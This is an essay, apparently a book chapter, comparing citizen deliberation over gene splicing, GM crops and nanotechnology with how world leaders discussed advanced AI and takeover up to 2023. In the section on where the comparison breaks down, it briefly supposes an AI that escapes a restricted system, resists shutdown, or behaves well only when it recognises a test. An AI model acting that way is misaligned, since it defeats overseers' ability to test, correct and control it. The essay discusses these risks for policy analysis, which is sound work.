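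### Cambridge, 1976–77

Recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, joins DNA from different organisms and usually puts the result into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In the mid-1970s some biologists worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Scientists debated the risk at the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) pointed out that they covered federally funded scientists but not industry.

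Harvard University wanted to build a special laboratory for gene-splicing experiments. Science for the People, an organisation of politically active scientists, reported in *Current Opinion* that the Cambridge City Council held two public hearings before overflow audiences, the first on the day the federal guidelines came out. At the second, on 7 July, councillors voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. They also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board.

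The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed residents from different backgrounds, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a businessman who had once been mayor, and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Some of them clearly knew a good deal of relevant science, but none was there to represent the researchers or their critics. In the City of Cambridge's letter of August 1976, Sullivan told councillors why he had rejected two other designs. He thought that if he mixed supporters and opponents with neutral citizens, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also decided against a board of biologists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

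Sullivan asked the board only whether recombinant DNA research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city, not whether people should alter living things at all. Members could hire scientific consultants with his approval, ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), request laboratory plans and take questions from residents. Their findings went to the city's health commissioner as advice.

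In January 1977 the eight members recommended letting the research go ahead in P3 laboratories, under the federal guidelines and some extra conditions. Probably the most important condition, according to *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's article in the Harvard Crimson, was that P3 experiments should use a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The board took this idea from a University of Michigan study. The Harvard biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had educated itself very successfully and shown "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed. His only reservation was that the conditions seemed strict enough for P4 experiments.

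The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, still wanted to extend the halt by 90 days, and the council compromised on 30. The extension did not affect Harvard, whose P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June, but MIT had to wait. The council lifted the halt in February, about seven months after imposing it. Its new rules went further than the federal guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine, they required the universities' biohazard committees to include representatives of laboratory technicians, and they required workers to have specific safety training. Over the next few years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research nationally, but none became law.

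### "GM Nation?", 2003

Britain's debate on GM crops was far bigger and started in much worse conditions. Ministers had lost public trust in the 1990s over BSE, or "mad cow" disease, and protesters had destroyed some of the fields in which the government was testing GM crops. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) traces the debate to a government advisory commission with members from several sides of the dispute. In 2001 the commission recommended a wide public discussion before anyone decided whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed in July 2002 and promised to listen to the public. She also ordered a scientific review and an economic study.

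A steering board independent of government ran the debate, on a budget that The Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* puts at £500,000. Nine workshops in November 2002, eight of them with people who were not already active on the issue, helped to identify the questions that mattered to the public. The main debate then lasted six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003, and had three parts:

- **Open meetings.** Anyone could attend. About 1,000 people came to six large national and regional events, and local authorities and voluntary groups held more than 600 others. The organisers estimated total attendance at 20,000.
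- **Questionnaires.** People could fill in a feedback form on paper or online, with thirteen statements to agree or disagree with and two open questions.
- **Recruited groups.** Seventy-seven people, selected to reflect the make-up of the population, met in ten groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and in between its members looked into GM for themselves and kept diaries.

The organisers expected people with strong opinions to be overrepresented at the open meetings, so they added the recruited groups, which they called "narrow-but-deep", as a check.

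Most of the people who filled in the forms opposed GM crops. *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), published by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reproduces the steering board's analysis of all 36,557 forms. Some 54% of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, 2% would accept them in any circumstances, and 8% were happy to eat GM food.

The recruited groups were less certain. They recognized that they knew little, were more willing to believe that GM crops might help poor countries or medicine, and did not share the unconditional opposition of many active participants. They still wanted more tests and firm regulation before any commercial planting. Their attitudes hardened as they learned more, according to the steering board's key messages, which GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (2003) also reproduces. Over the two weeks they became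 more worried about the risks, more convinced of some benefits, especially medical ones, and more doubtful about others.

It is unclear how much this hardening proves. Many members had relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from groups with a stake in the argument. The Open University also describes a letter to *Nature* in which Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed the steering board's use of the discussion groups as a control. The board had cited these groups as evidence that the wider public was not completely different from an activist minority. Afterwards the organisers put less weight on that claim and more on how the members' views had changed.

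### What a representative survey found

As a better check, the debate's official evaluators, an unpaid team of university researchers, commissioned the polling company MORI to interview 1,363 people at home between July and September 2003, using some of the same statements as the forms. According to Ipsos MORI's *GM Food*, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. People in the survey agreed with those who sent in forms that there were gaps in knowledge, but were far more hopeful about the benefits.

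| Statement | Agreed on feedback forms | Agreed in the MORI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about the long-term health effects of GM food | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |

The huge number of forms was no help. For a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage *p* is

*margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).*

At *p* = 50% this gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point for 36,557 people, 3 points for 1,363 and 11 points for 77. But the formula only accounts for chance in random sampling, not for people choosing to take part because they already have a strong opinion. A small representative survey can therefore be a better guide to national opinion than a much larger set of forms from volunteers.

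Campaigners were also well organised. The National Federation of Women's Institutes, which opposed GM crops, had used its website to urge members to attend in force, and observers at meetings counted five opponents for every other person in the room. Michael McCarthy reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that industry representatives claimed campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, but the steering board's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. His board had read a random sample of 200 written answers and found three people who had copied out the same list of questions. That check would detect a template letter, but not a campaign that encouraged supporters to answer in their own words.

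The forms also suggest that self-selection was a bigger problem than orchestration. About 69% of respondents had never been to a meeting about GM before the debate, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the 28% who had. Many people with no history of activism seem to have taken part because they were worried, so the audience could have been unrepresentative even if the organisers had banned every campaign group.

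Rowe and colleagues found that people enjoyed the large meetings and mostly thought the organisers ran them fairly and competently, but that participants were not particularly representative of the public and tended to be more negative about GM food. In a fuller assessment, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) called the debate innovative but flawed in design and execution. They blamed limited time and money, political pressure and the organisers' lack of expertise. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) called it "an opportunity missed" and held the government responsible for an "absurdly tight deadline". The scientific and economic studies came out too late to inform most of the discussion, and the field trial results did not appear until October.

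### What the British government decided

Beckett announced the government's decision on 9 March 2004. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, shows that she agreed in principle to commercial growing of one kind of GM maize under strict conditions, and opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that the government had tested. John Whittingdale, for the Conservatives, asked what the point of the debate had been if ministers ignored the 90% of the public who, he said, had opposed the crops. Even among people who had returned forms, fewer than 90% had opposed them. Beckett replied that the commission had meant the debate to explore people's concerns and questions, not to serve as a referendum. Andrew George, a Liberal Democrat, complained that MPs could now debate the matter only after the decision had been made.

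Beckett's choices matched the results of the field trials for each crop. The trials compared GM and conventional versions of each crop and counted the weeds, seeds and insects around them. GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for many groups of wildlife than the conventional crops, while GM maize was better, according to UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004). Beckett used the public's wish for caution, regulation and labelling to defend her general approach, but Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence to be minor and saw no clear sign of its results in the policy.

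Three weeks later, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain abandoned its plans. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that Bayer CropScience blamed government constraints for making the crop uneconomic, and that ministers no longer expected anyone to grow GM crops in the country for the foreseeable future. Opponents got much of what they had asked for, but it is hard to credit the debate with this. Shoppers may have had more influence. Large retailers already kept GM ingredients out of their own-brand food, and the government's economic study had concluded that public attitudes and retailers' policies would limit any profit from the crops.

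### Congress and superhuman AI, 2003

During Britain's debate over GM crops, some Americans were worrying about nanotechnology. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could together endanger humanity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) gave a wider audience a story about swarms of tiny, intelligent, self-reproducing robots. People used the term "grey goo" for the worst outcome, in which such machines consumed the world to make copies of themselves.

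The briefing for *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), a hearing the House Committee on Science held on 9 April, included both Joy's essay and Crichton's novel. The chairman, the Republican Sherwood Boehlert, did not share the fear of grey goo, but he was afraid that the debate itself might turn into grey goo. Nick Smith, another committee member, accused some groups of "scare-mongering tactics" and wanted scientists to answer them vigorously. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, said the lesson of nuclear power and GM food was that researchers could no longer simply tell the public to trust them.

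Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had written books predicting that machines would become more intelligent than people, was one of four witnesses. The committee had asked him, among other things, how policy makers should communicate with the public to allow a responsible debate. Kurzweil expected most technology to reach the nanoscale by the 2020s. He took the danger of self-replicating machines seriously but opposed Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research. He thought a broad ban would delay the benefits and push the work underground, where it would be more dangerous. He preferred narrow limits, such as a rule against building machines able to replicate in the natural environment, and more spending on defences. He pointed to computer viruses as a self-replicating threat that people had learned to contain. Opponents of a moratorium on AI now use much the same argument. Another witness,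 the political theorist Langdon Winner, suggested that Congress convene small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries.

The House passed its nanotechnology bill by 405 votes to 19 in May, and President George W. Bush signed the final version on 3 December. It authorised almost $3.7 billion of research over four years, according to AIP's *Presidents Signs Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) also required the national research programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause only required researchers to consider the subject, but it became law in the same year that Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing over whether Congress could handle the subject.

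The Act ordered officials to involve the public through "regular and ongoing public discussions", and suggested citizens' panels, educational events and consensus conferences, in which a lay panel questions experts and writes a report. The council in charge of the programme had to consider the resulting suggestions. These duties were weak, because the words "as appropriate" let officials choose the format, and the council did not have to report on whether it had followed citizens' recommendations. By contrast, it had to tell Congress each year how far the programme had followed those of its official advisory panel, drawn mainly from universities and industry. A separate section commissioned a single expert study on whether nanotechnology needed new safety standards. The study's topics included self-replicating machines and AI.

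The first national citizens' forum took place more than four years later. The CNS-ASU annual report, from a nanotechnology and society centre at Arizona State University, describes the National Citizens' Technology Forum as the first of its kind in the country on any scientific subject. The centre ran it with money from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) gives the official account. In March 2008, 86 people with no background in nanotechnology joined six panels around the country. According to Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*, they read background material, met in person and spent nine two-hour sessions online with experts. Each panel then wrote a report of its hopes, concerns and recommendations.

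The forum was about how to manage technologies that enhance human abilities. The Act had mentioned enhancing human intelligence and superhuman AI in the same clause, but the organisers chose only human enhancement. Participants became more concerned as they learned more, according to North Carolina State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*. Recruiters had told them the aim was to produce recommendations for policy makers, but *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later book chapter, found no formal or direct link between the results and any policy maker's decisions.

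### Competence, capture and influence

The Cambridge case is the best evidence against the objection that laypeople cannot judge technical risks. The board spent five months on one answerable question, with access to documents and consultants, and produced conditions that scientists on both sides respected. It chose between precautions that experts had already proposed, which is a more realistic job for citizens than inventing new ones. The British and American cases are less informative about competence. In both, participants' concern rose with their knowledge, but that could be because they understood the risks or because they had read alarming material. Checking their reasoning or what they had learned would be necessary to tell which.

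Activists had the most influence in dialogues that anyone could attend. Sullivan kept partisans off his board, and the American organisers recruited people without previous involvement. With these methods, though, only a few dozen people take part, and everyone else has to trust whoever picked them. A city manager who wanted a particular answer could have appointed people likely to give it. Choosing members by lot from a broad pool makes that harder, and campaigners can still appear as witnesses and answer the members' questions.

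The dialogues' influence on policy depended less on the quality of the discussion than on whether the authorities were waiting for the results. Cambridge had stopped the research until its board reported, and the council then largely did what the board advised. In Britain, companies had agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until the field trials were complete, and ministers followed the trials. American nanotechnology research carried on throughout, so no decision was waiting for the 2008 forum. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that citizens should ask, before taking part, which decision is on hold until they finish.

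### Where the comparison with AI takeover breaks down

Cambridge could protect its residents reasonably well on its own. A germ that escaped from Harvard would have threatened the neighbours first, and the city had authority over the building. If the researchers had moved to another state, most of the danger would have moved with them. A city that banned the training of frontier AI would not be protected from a takeover that began elsewhere. Even for GM maize, Britain had less control than its national debate implied, because EU member states jointly decided which GM crops could go on the market.

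The technologies also changed slowly enough for the procedures to keep up. Gene splicing was still recognisably the same technique in February 1977 as when the council halted it the previous July. Britain's field trials took about five years, and the crops were still the same at the end. If a board took seven months to study a frontier AI model, the developer might replace the model before the board reported.

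The greatest difference from AI takeover is that people could test much of what they feared about these technologies. Researchers could check whether a weakened strain of *E. coli* survived outside the laboratory, and could sow GM and conventional beet and count the weeds. Mistakes would probably have shown up while people could still correct them. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as years of experiments passed without the feared epidemics. Researchers can test parts of the takeover argument too, such as whether a model breaks out of a restricted computer system or resists being switched off. But they cannot run a trial of takeover itself, and a system capable of it might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

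Grey goo was more like AI takeover because it was speculative and worldwide, nobody could run a trial of it, and respected technologists disagreed about whether it deserved any attention. It also got the least public deliberation of the fears in these three cases. Congress referred the question of self-replicating machines to a panel of experts, and when citizens finally met in 2008, they discussed human enhancement instead.

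## What heads of government said about advanced AI before 2023

In 2003, President George W. Bush signed a nanotechnology bill that explicitly mentioned superhuman AI, but he did not discuss the subject in his *Statement on Signing the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Bush, 2003). The statement dealt almost entirely with the constitution. Bush objected to clauses that seemed to order officials to propose legislation to Congress, and promised to apply another clause in a way that respected equal protection of the laws. Presidents often confine signing statements to such points, so his silence on AI proves little. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2003) is better evidence, because officials wrote it to explain why the law mattered. They described sensors, cleaner energy, earlier detection of disease and the $849 million that Bush had requested for ten agencies, but did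 not mention AI or the public discussions that the law required.

Few statements about advanced AI are on record from other heads of government in the 2000s either, probably in large part because the technology was less advanced. The current wave of enthusiasm for AI began only around 2010, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On one popular test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. By then, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk had brought the fear of takeover to a wider audience.

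### The White House asks for comments, 2016

Barack Obama's administration was the first in Washington to invite the public to discuss advanced AI on a significant scale. In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops "to spur public dialogue", in a post that Robohub republished. The office held five workshops between 24 May and 7 July, each with a university or another outside partner. The one in Pittsburgh was about safety and control. More than 2,000 people attended the public events in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. Anyone could register for the Seattle workshop free of charge, but its co-host, the Tech Policy Lab (2016), advertised it as a conversation between government officials and leading experts from universities and industry.

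The office also asked for written comments on the topics of the workshops. It received 161 by the 22 July deadline, and two of its officials, Felten and Lyons (2016), released them in full that September. That was far fewer than the tens of thousands of forms in Britain's GM debate, and many came from researchers, companies and associations. But the topics included safety and control, and several respondents raised takeover. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, reproduces some of their comments.

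Bostrom's institute at Oxford recommended four lines of research, including how to ensure that people can interrupt a highly capable system and how to stop systems from taking their objectives too literally. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security, where people try to break their own systems. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and called for long-term discussion of the ethics of building it.

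Others thought the government should leave the subject alone. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become conscious and acquire a will of their own. But the usual argument assumes only a system that pursues a badly chosen objective. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, objected to officials using alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify, and wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. But he suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. This proposal, which did not depend on superintelligence, addressed what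 officials now call passive loss of control.

### "Little impact on current policy"

The administration published its conclusions in a committee report on 12 October 2016. The report describes recursive self-improvement, which it calls an "intelligence explosion", and a dystopian version in which humans are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Government documents rarely stated this fear so plainly. The report nevertheless concludes that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy".

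The committee gave two reasons. First, it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI, or AGI, was at least decades away. Second, it thought a government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund some research on longer-term ones.

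The second reason is sound, but only for measures that are worthwhile whichever of the two opposite beliefs is true, such as research into reliable software. A government can adopt those without settling the question or arguing about it in public. A cap on computing power or a moratorium would be expensive, and would make sense only if the danger is real. The committee could say that policy would be the same in both cases because it was not considering such measures. Neither were most of the people who sent comments. According to the National Science and Technology Council, their general view was that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time.

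The forecast was less certain than its wording suggested. The officials who introduced the report called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad intelligence comparable to people's within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied gave at least a 50% chance of human-level general AI by 2040. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% by 2040 would not normally call it very unlikely by 2036. The committee did acknowledge that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and that the field had a long history of excessive optimism.

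Obama had discussed the subject that August with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, editor of *Wired*. They talked for over an hour in the White House, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. When *Wired* published the interview, MIRI reported that Obama thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He mentioned Musk's fear of a superintelligent machine without mocking it, and saw "some prudence" in choosing benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. If it was three or five decades off, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

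That made takeover a distant question, though a real one, and his answer relied on there being a long and visible approach. The administration took the idea of benchmarks further than he did in the interview. It asked researchers at its workshops and meetings how a government could recognise progress towards general AI, and they suggested three kinds of milestone:

- a single system that succeeds at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the usual housework;
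- one method that handles work which previously required several;
- solutions to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another.

Within about four years, large language models could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, all after the same general training. This was substantial progress towards the second and third milestones, though the housework robot was still far off. A government waiting for all three milestones to be reached together would have missed the warning.

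The next administration, under Donald Trump, asked a narrower question in September 2018, when it gave the public a month to comment on an update to the government's AI research plan. The federal office that coordinates computing research lists replies from industry, academia and the private sector (NITRD, 2018).

### Putin's two remarks, September 2017

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin gave an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region for the start of the Russian school year. He told the students that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits this remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

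Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He meant that the leader in the technology would rule, not the technology itself, though people sometimes quote the remark as a warning about AI, and he did mention threats that were hard to predict. The remark assumes that a very powerful AI would do what its owner wanted, which people who worry about takeover doubt. According to AP's *Putin* (2017), he also said that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its knowledge, but this part received less attention. Whether or not he meant it, he was making an argument about the balance of power between countries.

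Putin had an unusually large audience for a remark about AI. The organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). He also suggested that they write essays on what Russia would be like on the threshold of the 2040s and 2050s, but this was a school exercise about the country's future in general and gave nobody a say in AI policy.

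Three weeks later, on 21 September, Putin came much closer to the subject of takeover when he visited the Moscow offices of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. As its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, explained the promise of AI, Putin asked when it would "eat us", in the translation used by Big Think's *Putin Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence and Elon Musk Is Alarmed*. Volozh, who was selling the technology, paused and said he hoped it never would. The conversation moved on to education and medical apps. In the milder version in *Yandex forecasts industrial revolution in 2020s*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, Putin asked when artificial intelligence would "consume" the human kind. TASS described him as concerned, but a single question on a company tour could as easily have been a joke.

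Putin returned to the subject in 2020, at a conference on AI. A Russian publication printed part of the transcript under the heading "Man must control machines" (Путин, in *Человек должен контролировать машины*). He acknowledged that AI carried dangers but said they depended on how carefully people used it, as with nuclear energy. He was again treating AI as a tool, since a reactor can melt down through carelessness but does not try to prevent people from shutting it down.

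Few other leaders were talking about AI. The United Nations General Assembly, which has 193 member states, held its annual debate in the same week as Putin's visit to Yandex. The secretary-general, António Guterres, mentioned AI in his speech, and he recalled in 2023 that only two other leaders had "even uttered the term". His count would miss anyone who talked about robots or automation instead, and it does not show what the two leaders said. It still suggests that AI rarely came up in ordinary diplomacy a year after Obama's interview.

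### May, Macron and Xi, 2018

Governments soon began to publish national AI strategies, and their leaders talked about AI mainly as an industry they wanted to win for their countries. In January 2018, Theresa May devoted much of her speech to executives and other governments at the World Economic Forum in Davos to making Britain a leader in AI. She wanted common rules for using it responsibly, and gave the example of algorithms that repeat their developers' biases. She also promoted a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise the government. She did not mention AI takeover or put any question to the British public.

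Emmanuel Macron gave *Wired* an interview in March 2018, as he launched France's AI strategy. He worried that American companies and the Chinese state would decide how AI treated privacy and individual freedom, so he wanted Europe to have an industry strong enough to make its own choices. He came closest to the question of control when asked about weapons, saying he firmly opposed letting a machine decide to kill because a human had to be responsible for that decision. This limit on what people should delegate is relevant to passive loss of control, but he presented it as a rule for armies and did not describe machines taking power.

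China's head of government is formally its premier, but Xi Jinping leads the country. In October 2018 he told a study session of the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and he asked for more work on identifying and preventing its potential risks. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often means that a technology does not leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers, and Xi told the same session that China must keep the core technologies of AI in its own hands. His words also resemble later language about losing control of AI, and he may well have had both meanings in mind. The session was closed, and the public learned about it from a summary in the state media.

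### Johnson's terminators, 2019

Boris Johnson went further than any of them on 24 September 2019, when he gave most of his speech at the UN General Assembly to new technology. He began by saying that people had controlled tools like print, steam and atomic power, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". Later he asked whether AI would mean helpful robots to wash and care for the elderly, or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race", according to the government's text (Johnson (2019), in *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*).

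Johnson was plainly joking about the terminators. He mentioned them just before "terrifying limbless chickens", his example of synthetic biology gone wrong, and tiny robots replicating inside people's cells, which recalled the grey goo of 2003. He then compared fear of new technology with the myth of Prometheus and the anti-vaccine movement, and said he rejected "this anti-scientific pessimism". News reports differed on the speech. UN News' *UK’s Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019) described it as mainly about the threat of AI "run amok", while Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019) noted laughs and baffled looks from the delegates.

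Johnson's jokes drew attention away from the stronger part of his speech. He asked whether machines alone should decide who gets a mortgage, an operation or a medicine, and how anyone could "plead with an algorithm". These questions clearly describe passive loss of control, which can happen without futuristic robots. He also worried about governments using machines they control for surveillance and censorship. By talking about terminators in the same speech, he made it easy for listeners to dismiss all these problems as science fiction.

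Johnson was concerned that academic committees, company boardrooms and industry standards groups were "writing the rulebooks of the future", and he wanted the ethical judgements behind new technology to be open to everyone. He proposed a set of global principles and a summit in London the following year, for which he hoped to assemble "the broadest possible coalition". He invited the governments in the hall but did not suggest consulting their citizens.

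His government was more sober in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, where it said that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned", or misaligned, AGI. Ministers planned to work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

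## 2023: leaders name the risk in public and discuss it in closed meetings

In 2021 the British government mentioned misaligned AGI in a strategy document that few voters would read. Two years later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told the public directly that humanity might lose control of AI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had changed the politics of the subject by showing millions of people what a language model could do. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Its lead signatories included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and it had nearly 34,000 signatures by December, according to Miller (2023), *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. No government adopted the pause. Leaders soon began to quote a shorter statement, published that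 spring, which made a much smaller request.

### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A few held public office, including the American congressman Ted Lieu and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang.

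The organisers thought that people who worried about the most severe risks found it hard to say so. They hoped to "open up discussion" and to show experts and public figures how many others shared their concern. Within five months the president of the European Commission, Britain's deputy prime minister and Sunak had all read the sentence out in major speeches. Quoting the heads of the industry let leaders present a worry about human extinction as ordinary prudence, when raising it in 2022 might have made them look eccentric.

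The statement was easy to quote partly because it left so much open. It does not mention takeover, and someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it in good conscience. It also recommends no policy, so leaders who quoted it could attach whichever measure they favoured without having to explain why they had not chosen a pause.

### Company heads and the Security Council

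Sunak had discussed the subject privately with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before their names appeared on the statement. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they talked about risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Officials did not record how likely anyone thought the existential threats were. The executives agreed to work with a new government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and described voluntary safety measures their companies might adopt. Sunak wanted guardrails "so that the public can have confidence" in AI. Joe Biden had met leading AI companies at the White House on 4 May.

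Governments were more open on 18 July, when Britain, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, convened the council's first debate on AI. According to the council's verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (2023), the secretary-general, António Guterres, told members that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the Statement on AI Risk, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, and that "we have not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind". He thought solving that problem might take decades, and suggested that people might have to change how they treated one another and other species, which could require decisions by humanity as a whole.

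Most governments focused on disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but several discussed keeping AI under human control. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, wanted to make sure people could "press the pause button at critical moments". Mozambique's deputy foreign minister proposed negotiating a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. He did not say what evidence would be credible, and a government that waited for proof might get it too late to negotiate a treaty.

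The members also disagreed about who should discuss the matter. Brazil's ambassador warned against treating AI mainly as a security problem and preferred the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. Ghana's ambassador agreed that the wider membership had an equal stake, and also wanted to include companies and universities. Russia's representative doubted that the subject belonged in the Council. He wanted specialists to identify the dangers first, which he expected to take years of discussion. To support his case, he read out an AI system's answer to whether AI threatened international peace, and the answer listed three ways it could.

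### September: the European Parliament and the General Assembly

Ursula von der Leyen, who leads the EU's executive, quoted the Statement on AI Risk to the European Parliament on 13 September (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She had opened her address by reminding members that Europeans would vote in under 300 days, and that AI's influence on their lives was among the things on their minds. But she proposed that advice on AI's risks and benefits come from a global body of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Still, she raised extinction before an elected body that could act, since the Parliament was then negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

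The UN General Assembly's annual debate began six days later. Guterres said that AI was now "on everyone's lips". He warned that generative AI might lead the world "into more danger than we can control", but added that many dangers of digital technology had already arrived. Biden said that people should govern the technology instead of "having it govern us".

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, gave the plainest description of takeover. After warning about lost jobs, crime and AI-driven wars, he described a possibly even greater threat, that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". He called on the leading nations to deal with it quickly and together, but didn't say how. He then spent several minutes on the benefits he expected, from longer lives to the end of traffic jams. Malta's prime minister, Robert Abela, took the opposite view. He complained of "deluded media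 headlines about the machines taking over", but gave no reason for thinking that machines could not take over. He thought leaders could make AI a force for good if they made the right decisions, and described Malta's pilot projects in healthcare and traffic management.

Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, devoted his speech to AI (Dowden 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*). He told delegates that the leading companies' stated aim was to build superintelligence, and that some of the people working on it thought it was only a few years away. He quoted the Statement on AI Risk and spoke of "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves". But he rejected the pause that experts had requested in March, because he did not believe "we can hold back the tide". He may have been right that Britain could not stop the race alone, but he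 treated the race as inevitable while addressing the one assembly where nearly every government was present and could at least have discussed stopping it.

### Sunak: "I won't hide them from you"

Sunak gave his own speech on 26 October at the Royal Society in London, six days before the AI summit he was to host at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said of the risks, "I won't hide them from you." He started with weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks, then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity "could lose control of AI completely", through what people sometimes called superintelligence. He quoted the Statement on AI Risk, but said this was not a risk "that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He noted that some experts thought it would never happen.

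A leader can consistently call a danger grave and ask people to stay calm about it, since governments prepare for many unlikely disasters without wanting citizens to worry. But how reassured people should be depends on how good the preparation is. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, arguing that companies should not be "marking their own homework". He refused to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That is a fair reason to delay detailed rules. It is also a reason to delay building the systems, but Sunak did not draw that conclusion.

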